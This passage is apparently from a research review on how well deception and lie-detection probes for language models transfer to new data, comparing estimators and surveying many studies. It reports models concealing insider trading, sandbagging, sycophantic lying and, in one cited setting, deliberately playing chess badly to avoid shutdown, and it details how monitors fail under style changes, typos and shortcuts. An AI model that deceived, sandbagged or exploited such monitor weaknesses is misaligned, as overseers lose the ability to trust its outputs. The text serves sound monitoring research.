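The best-known contrary result comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, they found that regularized logistic regression was the strongest of the deception probes they compared. They trained the probes on simple material, such as statements made under an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on more realistic responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including some in which the model conceals insider trading. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

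This result is evidence against simple probes generally overtaking fitted ones on new data, because the fitted probe still did best on test responses from different sources than the training data. But the scores were so close to 1 that no estimator could lead by much. The result also comes from a single large model, and Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes transfer better on larger models whichever estimator they used.

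The same kind of probe did far worse on new datasets in a later experiment. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* (2026), a LessWrong user first reproduced Apollo's nine published AUROCs exactly from the released scores, then trained logistic regression probes on five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The training data came from three of Apollo's sets of responses: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same set, but 0.468 on the other two sets, slightly worse than chance.

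Probes trained on role-play tended to score honest responses in the sandbagging set as more deceptive than deceptive ones on all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. When trained on the sandbagging set instead, even the smallest model's probe separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly. The role-play set uses free dialogue and the sandbagging set uses multiple choice, and the post suggests that the role-play probes had learned features of format or style.

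The experiment doesn't contradict Apollo's, because the small models were processing responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, and the training sets were different. It also provides no evidence about the effect of fitting, because it has no simple probe for comparison. Scores this far below 0.5 suggest that the difference between the class averages reversed along the probe's weights, which could make a difference-in-means probe fail just as badly.

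Other well-known reports of probe failure have the same limitation, because a simple probe might have failed too. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that linear classifiers trained on different tasks have little in common and fail to transfer, and that mixtures of probes do no better. It suggests this is probably because activations from different tasks form separate clusters, which is a property of the activations rather than the estimator. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression for their tests across kinds of lying, and a simple probe might also share the failures they measured.

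### Results by claim

The table lists each comparison separately, because one study can support a reversal for LDA and something weaker for logistic regression.

| Study | Fitted probe | Result on new data | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark, 2023 version | Logistic regression | Difference in means ahead, 86% to 73% | Neither, without a familiar-data score for the difference in means |
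| Marks and Tegmark, 2024 version | Logistic regression | Fitted probe ahead on the smallest model, about equal on two larger ones | Neither |
| Marks's comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?* | LDA | Difference in means ahead | Reversal |
| Mallen and colleagues, 2023 version | Logistic regression | Difference in means ahead, 0.81 to 0.74 | Reversal, if the familiar-data order matched the 2024 version |
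| Mallen and colleagues, 2023 version | LDA | Difference in means ahead, 0.81 to 0.73 | Reversal, on the same condition |
| Mallen and colleagues, 2024 version | Logistic regression | Nearly equal, 0.69 to 0.68 of the gap | Wider gap |
| Mallen and colleagues, 2024 version | LDA | Difference in means ahead, 0.69 to 0.60 of the gap | Reversal |
| *How well do truth probes generalise?* | Logistic regression | Little difference | Neither |
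| *How well do truth probes generalise?* | LDA | LDA clearly worst | Reversal |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Logistic regression | Fitted probe strongest | Neither |
| *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* | Logistic regression | Mean AUROC of 0.468, no simple probe tested | Neither |

### Is the covariance correction to blame?

One reading of these results is that correcting for the covariance without regularization is fragile, while it remains unclear whether regularized logistic regression or the difference in means transfers better. The first claim fits the averages, since LDA transferred worse on average than the difference in means in every study that compared them, though it did better on Llama-2 7B and on the task about whether one sentence implies another.

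The cause of LDA's losses is less clear. It could be a poorly estimated covariance or a real change in covariance, as in the formality example.

The quirky models provide a rough test of whether estimation error is the main problem. If it were, LDA should fall furthest behind the difference in means on models with the longest activations, which have the most covariances to estimate. In the December 2023 results, LDA trailed by 0.09 on the smallest Pythia model, with 1,024 entries per activation, and by 0.10 on the largest, with 5,120. On Llama-2 7B, with 4,096 entries, it led by 0.09. These results don't show the expected trend, which is some evidence for a real change in covariance. The test is rough because activations can vary along far fewer dimensions than they have entries. None of the studies measured LDA's transfer at different values of the constant k, so they also don't show how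 much regularization would help.

Whether logistic regression transfers better or worse than the difference in means is undecided, but the results aren't random. The difference in means did better on arithmetic and when moving from easy to hard questions. Logistic regression did better on the quirky study's language tasks, when moving from truthful to untruthful prompts, on fully retrained models and on Apollo's deception tests. Monitoring for deception is more like the cases where logistic regression did better, so on present evidence a developer has no good reason to replace a regularized deception probe with a difference in means just to improve transfer.

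The results also depend partly on how researchers set up the comparison. With classes of equal size, logistic regression approaches the difference in means as its penalty grows, so each study compares one end of a range with a single point along it. Mallen and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 for every model and task. A stronger penalty might have closed the gap where the difference in means did better, and a different penalty might have outperformed both probes where the difference in means did worse.

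## What happens to transfer as data, model access and training increase

Besides weakening a penalty, a developer can optimize a tool more heavily by collecting more examples, building a larger probe, giving the tool access to more of the model, or retraining the model.

### More transcripts of one kind of lie

Goyal and colleagues varied the number of labelled transcripts, the size of the probe and the parts of the audited model it could read. They used four open models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and lying replies. In the training transcripts, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model usually gets the same statement right under neutral prompts.

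The researchers then scored the finished probes, without refitting, on three other kinds of lie. In the first, the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question when a user with a stated harmful purpose asks. In the second, the model gives such a user the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question. In the third, the "convincing game", the model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be, such as selfish instead of supportive. The researchers also scored the denials of knowledge on their own, which is a harder test because honest and lying replies then use much the same words. Some models lacked data for some tests, which left 11 combinations of model and test.

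The table shows the average AUROC of probes with access to all the hidden layers in the study. The scores on familiar lies are for the largest probes, and those on new lies are averages over all probe sizes.

| Training transcripts | Familiar lies | New lies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.695 |
| 180 | 0.959 | 0.700 |
| 300 | 0.971 | 0.701 |
| 560 | 0.981 | 0.695 |
| 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.689 |
| 1,800 | 0.991 | 0.681 |
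| 3,000 | 0.993 | 0.668 |

Transfer held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while the score on familiar lies kept rising. Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts, transfer fell least for probes that could read only one hidden layer, by an average of 0.015. This supports the claim that transfer falls as fitting increases.

The individual combinations give weaker support than the smooth averages. Transfer fell in seven of the 11 combinations and rose in four. The largest fall was 0.157, for Mistral on multiple-choice lies, and the largest rise was 0.072, for Gemma on the convincing game. Goyal and colleagues also made 330 finer comparisons that separate probe sizes and layers. Transfer fell by more than the combined confidence intervals in 82 of these and rose by more than that in 50. In the other 198, the change was within the combined intervals.

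The added transcripts also became repetitive. Each statement appears in six to 12 transcripts, and the sets of 3,000 included every training statement available for each model, as did the sets of 1,800 for Mistral and Llama. The steepest part of the decline, from 0.681 to 0.668, therefore came when the researchers were mostly adding replies about the same statements. Narrow training data may explain part of the loss, which might not have occurred with 3,000 transcripts covering many kinds of lie.

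How the probe's inputs were standardized mattered about as much as the amount of data. Before scoring new lies, the researchers standardized each input using its average and spread in the training transcripts, as a developer would have to do in deployment. Using the new transcripts' averages and spreads instead changed the mean AUROC by up to 0.03 or 0.04 on three of the four tests.

### Access to the model's hidden layers

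Transfer declined only in probes that could read hidden layers. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised transfer by 0.010 for probes that read only the text, and by 0.033 for probes that also read eight numbers summarizing the probabilities the model gave to the words of its reply.

One possible reason is that hidden layers can reveal the instruction to lie. The probes never read the system prompt, but the model had processed it before computing the activations. A probe could therefore score well on familiar lies by detecting traces of the instruction, which wouldn't help with lies that arise without one. Llama's results fit this explanation. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, its AUROC was 0.49 lower on multiple-choice lies than on familiar lies, but only 0.18 lower on the convincing game, where the system prompts can also tell the model to lie.

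On familiar lies, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. On new lies, the gain from access depended on the test. For false denials of knowledge, going from text alone to full access raised AUROC from 0.405 to 0.678 on Mistral and from 0.628 to 0.870 on Qwen, but only from 0.539 to 0.559 on Llama.

Giving probes access to hidden layers made some of them worse at detecting multiple-choice lies. Llama's probes scored 0.570 with the text and the eight probability numbers, but 0.492 when all the hidden layers were added. Mistral's fell from 0.558 to 0.471. On familiar lies, adding the hidden layers raised the largest probes' AUROC from 0.915 to 0.989 on Llama and from 0.883 to 0.989 on Mistral. The ranking of the two sets of inputs therefore reversed between familiar and multiple-choice lies, although all four transfer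 scores are too close to chance for the probes to be useful. Qwen's probes showed no significant decline on multiple-choice lies.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight numbers transfer better because they describe the model's output probabilities and depend little on the task. Hidden layers contain much more detail about the particular kind of lie, which gives a probe more to overfit.

### Larger probes transferred slightly better

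Making the probes 25 times larger raised their average performance on new lies by 0.030, slightly more than the 0.023 gain on familiar lies. Transfer improved in 86% of 616 comparisons. It rose by more than the combined confidence intervals in 155 comparisons and fell by that much in seven. The effect was more consistent than that of extra data, and it contradicts a general rule that more fitting harms transfer.

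Some of the gain may reflect how poor the smallest probes were. The parts that read hidden layers were only three units wide, and the probes' scores varied the most between random starting points, with a standard deviation of up to 0.131.

A larger probe also doesn't necessarily fit its training data more closely. For each size, the researchers used cross-validation to choose the learning rate, the regularization and the number of passes over the data. Half of the final fits used 19 passes or fewer. A developer who enlarged a probe without retuning these settings might get a different result.

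Goyal and colleagues also fitted a regularized logistic regression to the same inputs. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, it scored between 0.992 and 1.000 on familiar lies, slightly better than the neural networks on all four models. They did not report its transfer scores or test a difference-in-means probe. Their results therefore show how transfer changes with more data, access or parameters, but not whether a simple linear probe would have beaten the networks on new lies.

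### Five probe designs and 29 datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) is a second test of more elaborate probes, with many more sources of data. It trains probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It combines 29 public datasets, with 168,440 prompts in total, and holds out one dataset at a time while training on the other 28. On unseen prompts from the datasets used in training, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998.

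The simplest of the five designs was a linear probe that used only the end of the user's message. A second linear probe used the average of the last 16 activations. The multilayer probe passed every token's activation through a small neural network and averaged the results. The attention probe applied attention heads to the outputs of a similar network. The fifth design, MultiMax, used the highest scores instead of a weighted average.

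| Probe | Mean AUROC within each new dataset | AUROC with new datasets pooled | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, end of message | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Multilayer | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

The attention probe had the highest AUROC and the simplest linear probe had the lowest, so there is no reversal by this measure. The evidence is limited because AUROC requires both malicious and harmless prompts, and only seven of the datasets contain both. Across those seven, the linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.164, which is larger than the gap between the two probes. The accuracy column covers all 29 datasets.

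By the second measure, the multilayer probe was the worst of the five, although it ranked prompts within each dataset better than the simplest linear probe. An invented example shows how this can happen. In dataset A, a probe scores two harmless prompts 0.1 and 0.2 and two malicious ones 0.3 and 0.4. In dataset B, it scores two harmless prompts 0.6 and 0.7 and two malicious ones 0.8 and 0.9. The AUROC is 1 within each dataset. When the datasets are pooled, the harmless prompts from B outscore the malicious ones from A, so only 12 of the 16 harmless-malicious pairs are in the right order and the AUROC falls to 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would miss every malicious prompt in A and flag every harmless one in B.

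Pooling may exaggerate the problem here, because a separately trained probe scored each held-out dataset, while a deployed monitor would usually be a single probe. But individual probes also put entire datasets on the wrong side of the threshold. In one dataset of harmless conversations where a model uses software tools, all five designs flagged at least 97% of the data as malicious.

The ranking of the designs also changed from one unfamiliar dataset to the next. On attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the linear probe at the end of the message caught every attack and MultiMax caught 6.6%. On harmless requests to use tools, the same linear probe cleared 7.3% and MultiMax cleared 99.9%.

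### Probe size or reading position?

The five designs differ in both their complexity and which tokens they read. David and colleagues separated the two by introducing about three small typing errors near the end of each message, such as a typo in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the simplest linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The multilayer, attention and MultiMax probes, which read the whole message, lost at most half a percentage point.

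A multilayer network that read only the end of the message lost 12.5 points, nearly the same as the linear probe's 12.0. A more elaborate network on the same activation therefore gave no protection, but reading more tokens did. When the researchers put typos in every second word, the multilayer probe lost 16.8 points, the linear probe 6.9 and the attention probe 3.8. Learned weights can reduce the influence of damaged tokens, but simple averaging can't ignore them when there are so many.

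Where a probe read also affected its accuracy on new datasets. When the researchers added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after each message and retrained the linear probe to read at the end of that passage, its accuracy on held-out datasets rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, slightly above the attention probe's. At least some of the elaborate designs' lead over the simplest probe therefore came from where they read.

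The researchers allowed up to 1,000 passes over the data for the linear probes but only five for the neural networks, so the more elaborate designs were not more heavily optimized in every sense.

### Retraining the whole network

A probe leaves the model unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning retrains all the model's weights to turn it into a classifier. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning of image networks with training only the last layer. Last-layer training is the simple tool here. It is a regularized logistic regression, which was the more heavily fitted tool in most of the probe comparisons.

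They tested ten shifts, including sketches to photographs and paintings, and satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The first two rows show a reversal. Fine-tuning did worse on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets that other researchers had designed to replicate the original data closely. Miller and colleagues found that, on this type of shift, models that do better on the original data also do better on the new data. The sketch dataset has a large influence on the average. On it, training only the last layer did better even on familiar data, and led by 24 points on new data. Without the sketches, last-layer training's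 average lead on new data shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0, but the reversal remains.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the result to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the network's features for inputs like the training data but leaves them mostly unchanged for other inputs. The last layer then adapts to the changed features and handles the unchanged ones badly.

A small invented network shows the mechanism. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced a feature equal to this sum. The last layer multiplies the feature by v, which starts at 0. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. If the developer trains only v, v rises to 1 and the network is correct for every input.

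Full fine-tuning can also change the feature, which is now b·x₁ + x₂, with b starting at 1. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is 0 in every training example, which makes that weight's gradient 0. The network fits the training data perfectly when v × b = 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps b² − v² at its starting value of 1, so training ends at b = 1.27 and v = 0.79. But when x₁ is 0, the trained network returns only 79% of the correct output. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.79 during training.

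Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks whose training data don't cover every input direction. If the pretrained features are perfect, training only the last layer gives no error on new data, while full fine-tuning from a random last layer has some error on new data throughout training. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on familiar data because it can correct the features for that data.

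Their experiments support parts of this account. Even when they used the new data to choose fine-tuning's learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy on that data, against 67.1% for last-layer training. Fine-tuning also moved the features of familiar images further than those of new images, as the theory predicts, but only about 13% further on the dataset they report in most detail. When they started from a network with worse features, full fine-tuning did better on new data, reaching 71% against 66% for last-layer training. Keeping the original features therefore helps only if those features are good.

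### Training the last layer first

In the invented network, a developer who first trains v alone brings it to 1. This leaves no error, so full fine-tuning afterward doesn't change the feature. Kumar and colleagues prove that this two-stage method works when the features are perfect. The features in their experiments were imperfect, but the method still had the best average on both familiar and new data, and it changed the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. So a more heavily fitted tool can transfer better than a simple one if its training starts from a good point.

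*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports a similar benefit in language models, where the two-stage method generally changed features less than ordinary fine-tuning and was more accurate on data from new sources.

But preserving features isn't always best. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) used synthetic images in which a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label. Full fine-tuning was especially likely to rely on the simple feature. When that feature matched the label in at least 99% of training images, training only the last layer protected best against this. When the match was weaker, changing the features moderately helped if training started from a suitable last layer.

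Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a task that needs one feature the pretrained network lacks. Training the last layer first gives the existing features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. In their small experiment, full fine-tuning from that starting point doesn't reach zero error. They prove that training both layers together, with the last layer changing much faster than the hidden layer, can learn the new feature and keep the old ones. Kumar and colleagues had found that training the last layer first and then the whole network worked better than a faster last layer on one of their image datasets, so the best method may depend on whether the task needs new features.

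### Fine-tuned lie detectors

Fine-tuning a language model to detect lies gave a less severe result than full fine-tuning did on images. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, used about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models, collected in 12 settings that put the models under pressure to lie. In one, a model playing a publicist denies a fact that it confirms when asked neutrally. In another, a model that will be shut down if it plays chess too well deliberately chooses a bad move. Other settings lead models to agree with a user's mistake or give a false explanation of their reasoning.

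The researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma-3 family to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for up to five passes over about 5,000 examples. They trained the models on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 training steps, which used 400 examples, and further passes didn't close the gap between trained and new types. The researchers describe the result on new types as a plateau, so the study doesn't support the claim that transfer falls as fitting increases.

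The natural simple baseline is the same model without fine-tuning, asked whether the transcript contains a lie. The fine-tuned detector's score fell by at least 0.20 from trained to new types, whereas the baseline scored only 0.60 on trained types and had little room to fall. Fine-tuning therefore widened the gap between trained and new types, but the detector still did slightly better than the baseline on new types.

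Transfer varied greatly between types of lie. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) worked reasonably well on other forms. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost always failed to recognize deliberate underperformance. Some of the low scores may also come from labelling errors. When another model, GPT-5, reviewed the original labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed. A detector can learn the labelling errors in the types it trains on, but this won't help it on new types with different errors.

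Feature distortion could contribute to the gap, but we can't tell from this study because it has no probe trained on the unchanged model's activations. Hopkins and colleagues note that such methods might do better, but expect them to have their own transfer problems.

Using a larger model often helped more than fine-tuning a smaller one. With simple prompts and no training on lies, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. It differs from the fine-tuned Gemma detectors in both model and method, so the gap between them doesn't show that fine-tuning did harm. The researchers also fine-tuned larger models, including Qwen3-235B, but the results were inconclusive, partly because the prompted versions left little room for improvement.

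## What failing detectors had learned

A detector can fail on new data because its training examples were too narrow, no matter how its developer fitted it. To test this explanation, a researcher can keep the estimator the same and change the training data. If the detector then works on the new data, strong fitting wasn't enough to cause the failure.

### Adding styles to the training data

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) ran this test on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used system prompts to instruct the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, then applied regularized logistic regression probes to the activation at the last token of each reply. On clean examples, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

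A change of style alone made these probes much less reliable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested them on eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm. Their average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, about chance, on the largest model. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four, where the AUROCs were 0.979 and 0.983.

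Both the original and repaired detectors used logistic regression, so narrow training data caused most of the collapse. The experiment didn't include a difference-in-means probe, so we can't tell whether a simpler tool trained on the clean examples would have done better.

The repair also doesn't extend to deception in general. Kumar tested new styles of one kind of material, in which a system prompt tells the model to lie. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model answered correctly anyway, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction to lie. Probes also transferred badly between this material and other kinds of deception, such as role-play. On the two largest models, retraining a probe at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception didn't help.

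Kumar's results show that much of the information useful for detecting deception lies outside the direction along which the data varied most. That direction alone gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while a linear classifier on the five leading directions scored above 0.90 on every model. Kumar concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction, but the results don't show this, because a linear classifier on five directions still computes its score along one direction, a weighted sum of the five.

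### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical claims, facts about fictional worlds ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and moral judgements. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a logistic regression probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

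These probes failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user with an impressive biography had endorsed a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The second kind came from the dataset in which the model pretends to be dishonest, so its true statements count as lies.

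A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. So a single direction works for every kind of lie in the study, but training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. However, the joint training data included sycophantic lies, and the test used other examples from the same datasets, so the result doesn't show that varied training catches a kind of lie the developer left out. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

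They also cite a more encouraging result from Liu, Chen, Cheng and He (2024), who found that truth probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks, while those trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on other data.

A probe's performance also depends on the model it monitors. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the version that Meta had trained further as a chat assistant. Neither the estimator nor the variety of the training statements explains this difference.

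To choose a probe, Ying and colleagues compared logistic regression, the difference in means and LDA by average transfer among the truth types. They selected logistic regression with a penalty of 0.0001, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used 1. A lightly regularized probe transferred best on these statements, which is evidence against a general rule that fitting the training data more closely harms transfer. The comparison somewhat favoured logistic regression, because Ying and colleagues had used it to pick the candidate layers, and it didn't measure which estimator transfers best to sycophantic lies.

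A claim about how a model represents lying can also depend on how strongly the researcher regularized the probe. In two Qwen models, the researchers had to raise the regularization penalty to 1 before their probes showed that chat training had moved sycophantic lying away from the other kinds of truth.

### When two labels agree on every training example

In an extreme case, the training data don't show which property a probe should detect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

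Jayabahu fitted logistic regression probes for the true bit using only conversations with allies. In these, the game always requires the true bit as the answer, so a truth probe and an answer probe would have identical training labels, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1, and a probe that ranks the required answers correctly ranks the truth in exactly the wrong order.

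Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to teach a Gemma 2 model to lie to every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

The mixed training set had twice as many examples, so variety wasn't the only change, but doubling the number of conversations with allies would have left the two labels identical. A more serious limit is that the system prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt. We may learn little from it about truths that a model has to work out.

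Aliasing doesn't always make a detector fail. In the same model, a probe trained only on allies ranked the truth perfectly at earlier layers. Mallen and colleagues found a similar difference between layers in their quirky models.

Small changes in the training prompt can also determine whether a probe works on new data. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. A probe trained on ally conversations from one version had an AUROC of 0.080 on that version's rival conversations, while a probe trained on another version had 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Both probes used the same estimator and penalty, and both classified the first version's held-out ally conversations perfectly, so nobody could have chosen between them by testing on allies.

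### Detecting the instruction to lie

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026), an earlier version of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the wording of the instruction pair affects a deception probe. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts in the replies, and 0.6% for the choice of tokens.

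These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs but tried only three layers, and all the sets of facts consisted of short statements. Every probe was a logistic regression, so the study gives no share for the fitting method. It shows that the choice of instruction pair can matter greatly, but not that it matters more than the fitting method.

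The standard pair, which contrasts an honest person with a deceptive one, gave an AUROC of only 0.374 on a test where models face pressure to misstate facts they know. A pair about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697, though the researchers picked that pair using the test results. Probes trained directly on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine out of ten, so the activations contained enough information to separate those examples.

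In one test, the model spoke for an aircraft manufacturer, a role that pressured it to lie. It told the truth, but the standard probe flagged the reply as deceptive. The researchers suggest that this probe may respond to a model departing from what its role calls for, while a probe trained on a pair about outright lies depends more on whether the statement is correct.

A probe can also learn to recognize the instruction to deceive instead of the deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on lies that followed an instruction to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies that the models told without one.

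This failure had little effect on the overall scores because spontaneous lies made up only 9% of the deceptive responses for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one. A detector that ranked every instructed lie above every truthful response, but ranked spontaneous lies at random, would still have AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.98, respectively.

Apollo Research says on its *All Science Papers* page that its deception probe may partly detect text about deception instead of text that deceives. The evidence is that the probe's scores are far lower on ordinary responses unrelated to deception.

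### Detecting the author or the task

Text classifiers can learn equally irrelevant features, such as which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging with probes on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a passage. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging when the test mixed responses from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive responses came from the same model.

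The probes had learned which model wrote each response. They could separate one model's honest responses from another's, although neither set contained any deception. Using a difference in means could lead to the same mistake, because two models with different writing habits have different average embeddings. A method that compares a model's behaviour across contexts caught 67% of the sandbagging with 5% false alarms, so some evidence of sandbagging was available.

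In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a similar shortcut in detectors of hallucinations (claims that a model makes up). The detectors' usual benchmark, RAGTruth, has three tasks: answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into prose. For one Llama-2 model, human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of its structured-data responses, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

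Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that labels every response to the structured-data task a hallucination and every other response correct. The rule ignores the content of the response, yet its AUROC was 0.71. The leading detector, ReDeEP, had 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version. A linear probe identified the structured-data task from the model's activations with an AUROC of 1.0, so any detector that uses those activations can use this shortcut.

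The table compares ReDeEP with three other detectors for the same model. SAPLMA is a small neural network, and a random forest combines many decision trees. The last column gives the AUROC on SQuAD, a different question-answering dataset.

| Detector | All RAGTruth tasks | Questions | Structured data | Summaries | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.514 |
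| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.552 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.503 |

Every detector scores higher on the combined benchmark than on any single task, because the combined score also rewards it for recognizing the task. On SQuAD, all four score close to chance. Logistic regression, the simplest of them, dropped more in score than SAPLMA did, so these results don't support the view that elaborate fitting caused the drop.

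ReDeEP has only a few settings to tune, but even so, the tuned values were specific to one dataset. On a second Llama model, its AUROC on the Dolly dataset was 0.62 after tuning on Dolly and 0.50 after tuning on RAGTruth.

### Baselines that use only the wording

A developer can measure how much of a probe's score the surface of the text could explain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trains ordinary classifiers on counts of short strings of letters and words, using the same labels and the same division into training and test data as a published probe. Garg calls the result the floor. If a perfect score is 1, the share of the remaining range that the probe covers is

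share = (probe score − floor) / (1 − floor)

Garg applied this to the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark. The floor was near chance for most of their datasets. For the two sets of number comparisons, it was between 0.97 and 0.99 because the number words nearly determine whether a statement is true. A high score within those two datasets is therefore little evidence that a model represents truth.

The transfer results were more impressive. A wording-only classifier trained on the number comparisons was right on 49% of the Spanish translations, while the published probes reached 97%. The probes therefore covered 0.94 of the range between the classifier's accuracy and perfect accuracy, or (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49). Marks and Tegmark's other methods also transferred well here, so this advantage isn't specific to the difference in means.

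Other published probes did worse by this standard. Some predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Predictions from the wording of the conversations alone were 0.92 to 0.98 accurate, because the conversations had been written to reveal these attributes. The chatbot may still represent the attributes internally, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show that it does.

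The baseline can miss shortcuts that are not in the text it uses. For example, both halves of an instruction pair contain the same reply, so a classifier that uses only the reply can do no better than chance, but the probe may still have learned to detect traces of the instruction. To rule that out, a developer needs examples of lies that no instruction caused.

Garg also estimates a ceiling, the best score any method could get from the available information. In a simulated task, a small network similar to a language model had to combine the results of several noisy studies. After a shift in the data, a probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the shift and 82% after it. The network's representation was as good as before, but the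 data had become less informative. A detector's score may likewise fall because the new data is harder.

### Narrow data and strong fitting as separate causes

An estimator can use a shortcut only if the training data contains it, but estimators differ in how much weight they give it. An invented version of Jayabahu's game shows both effects. Suppose an activation has a truth feature and an answer feature with independent noise. With allies, the class averages differ by 1 on the truth feature and by 2 on the answer feature. With rivals, the difference on the answer feature changes sign.

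| Noise variance of truth, answer | Direction trained on allies | AUROC with allies | AUROC with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | Difference in means | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 1, 9 | Fisher | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 9, 1 | Difference in means | 0.84 | 0.28 |
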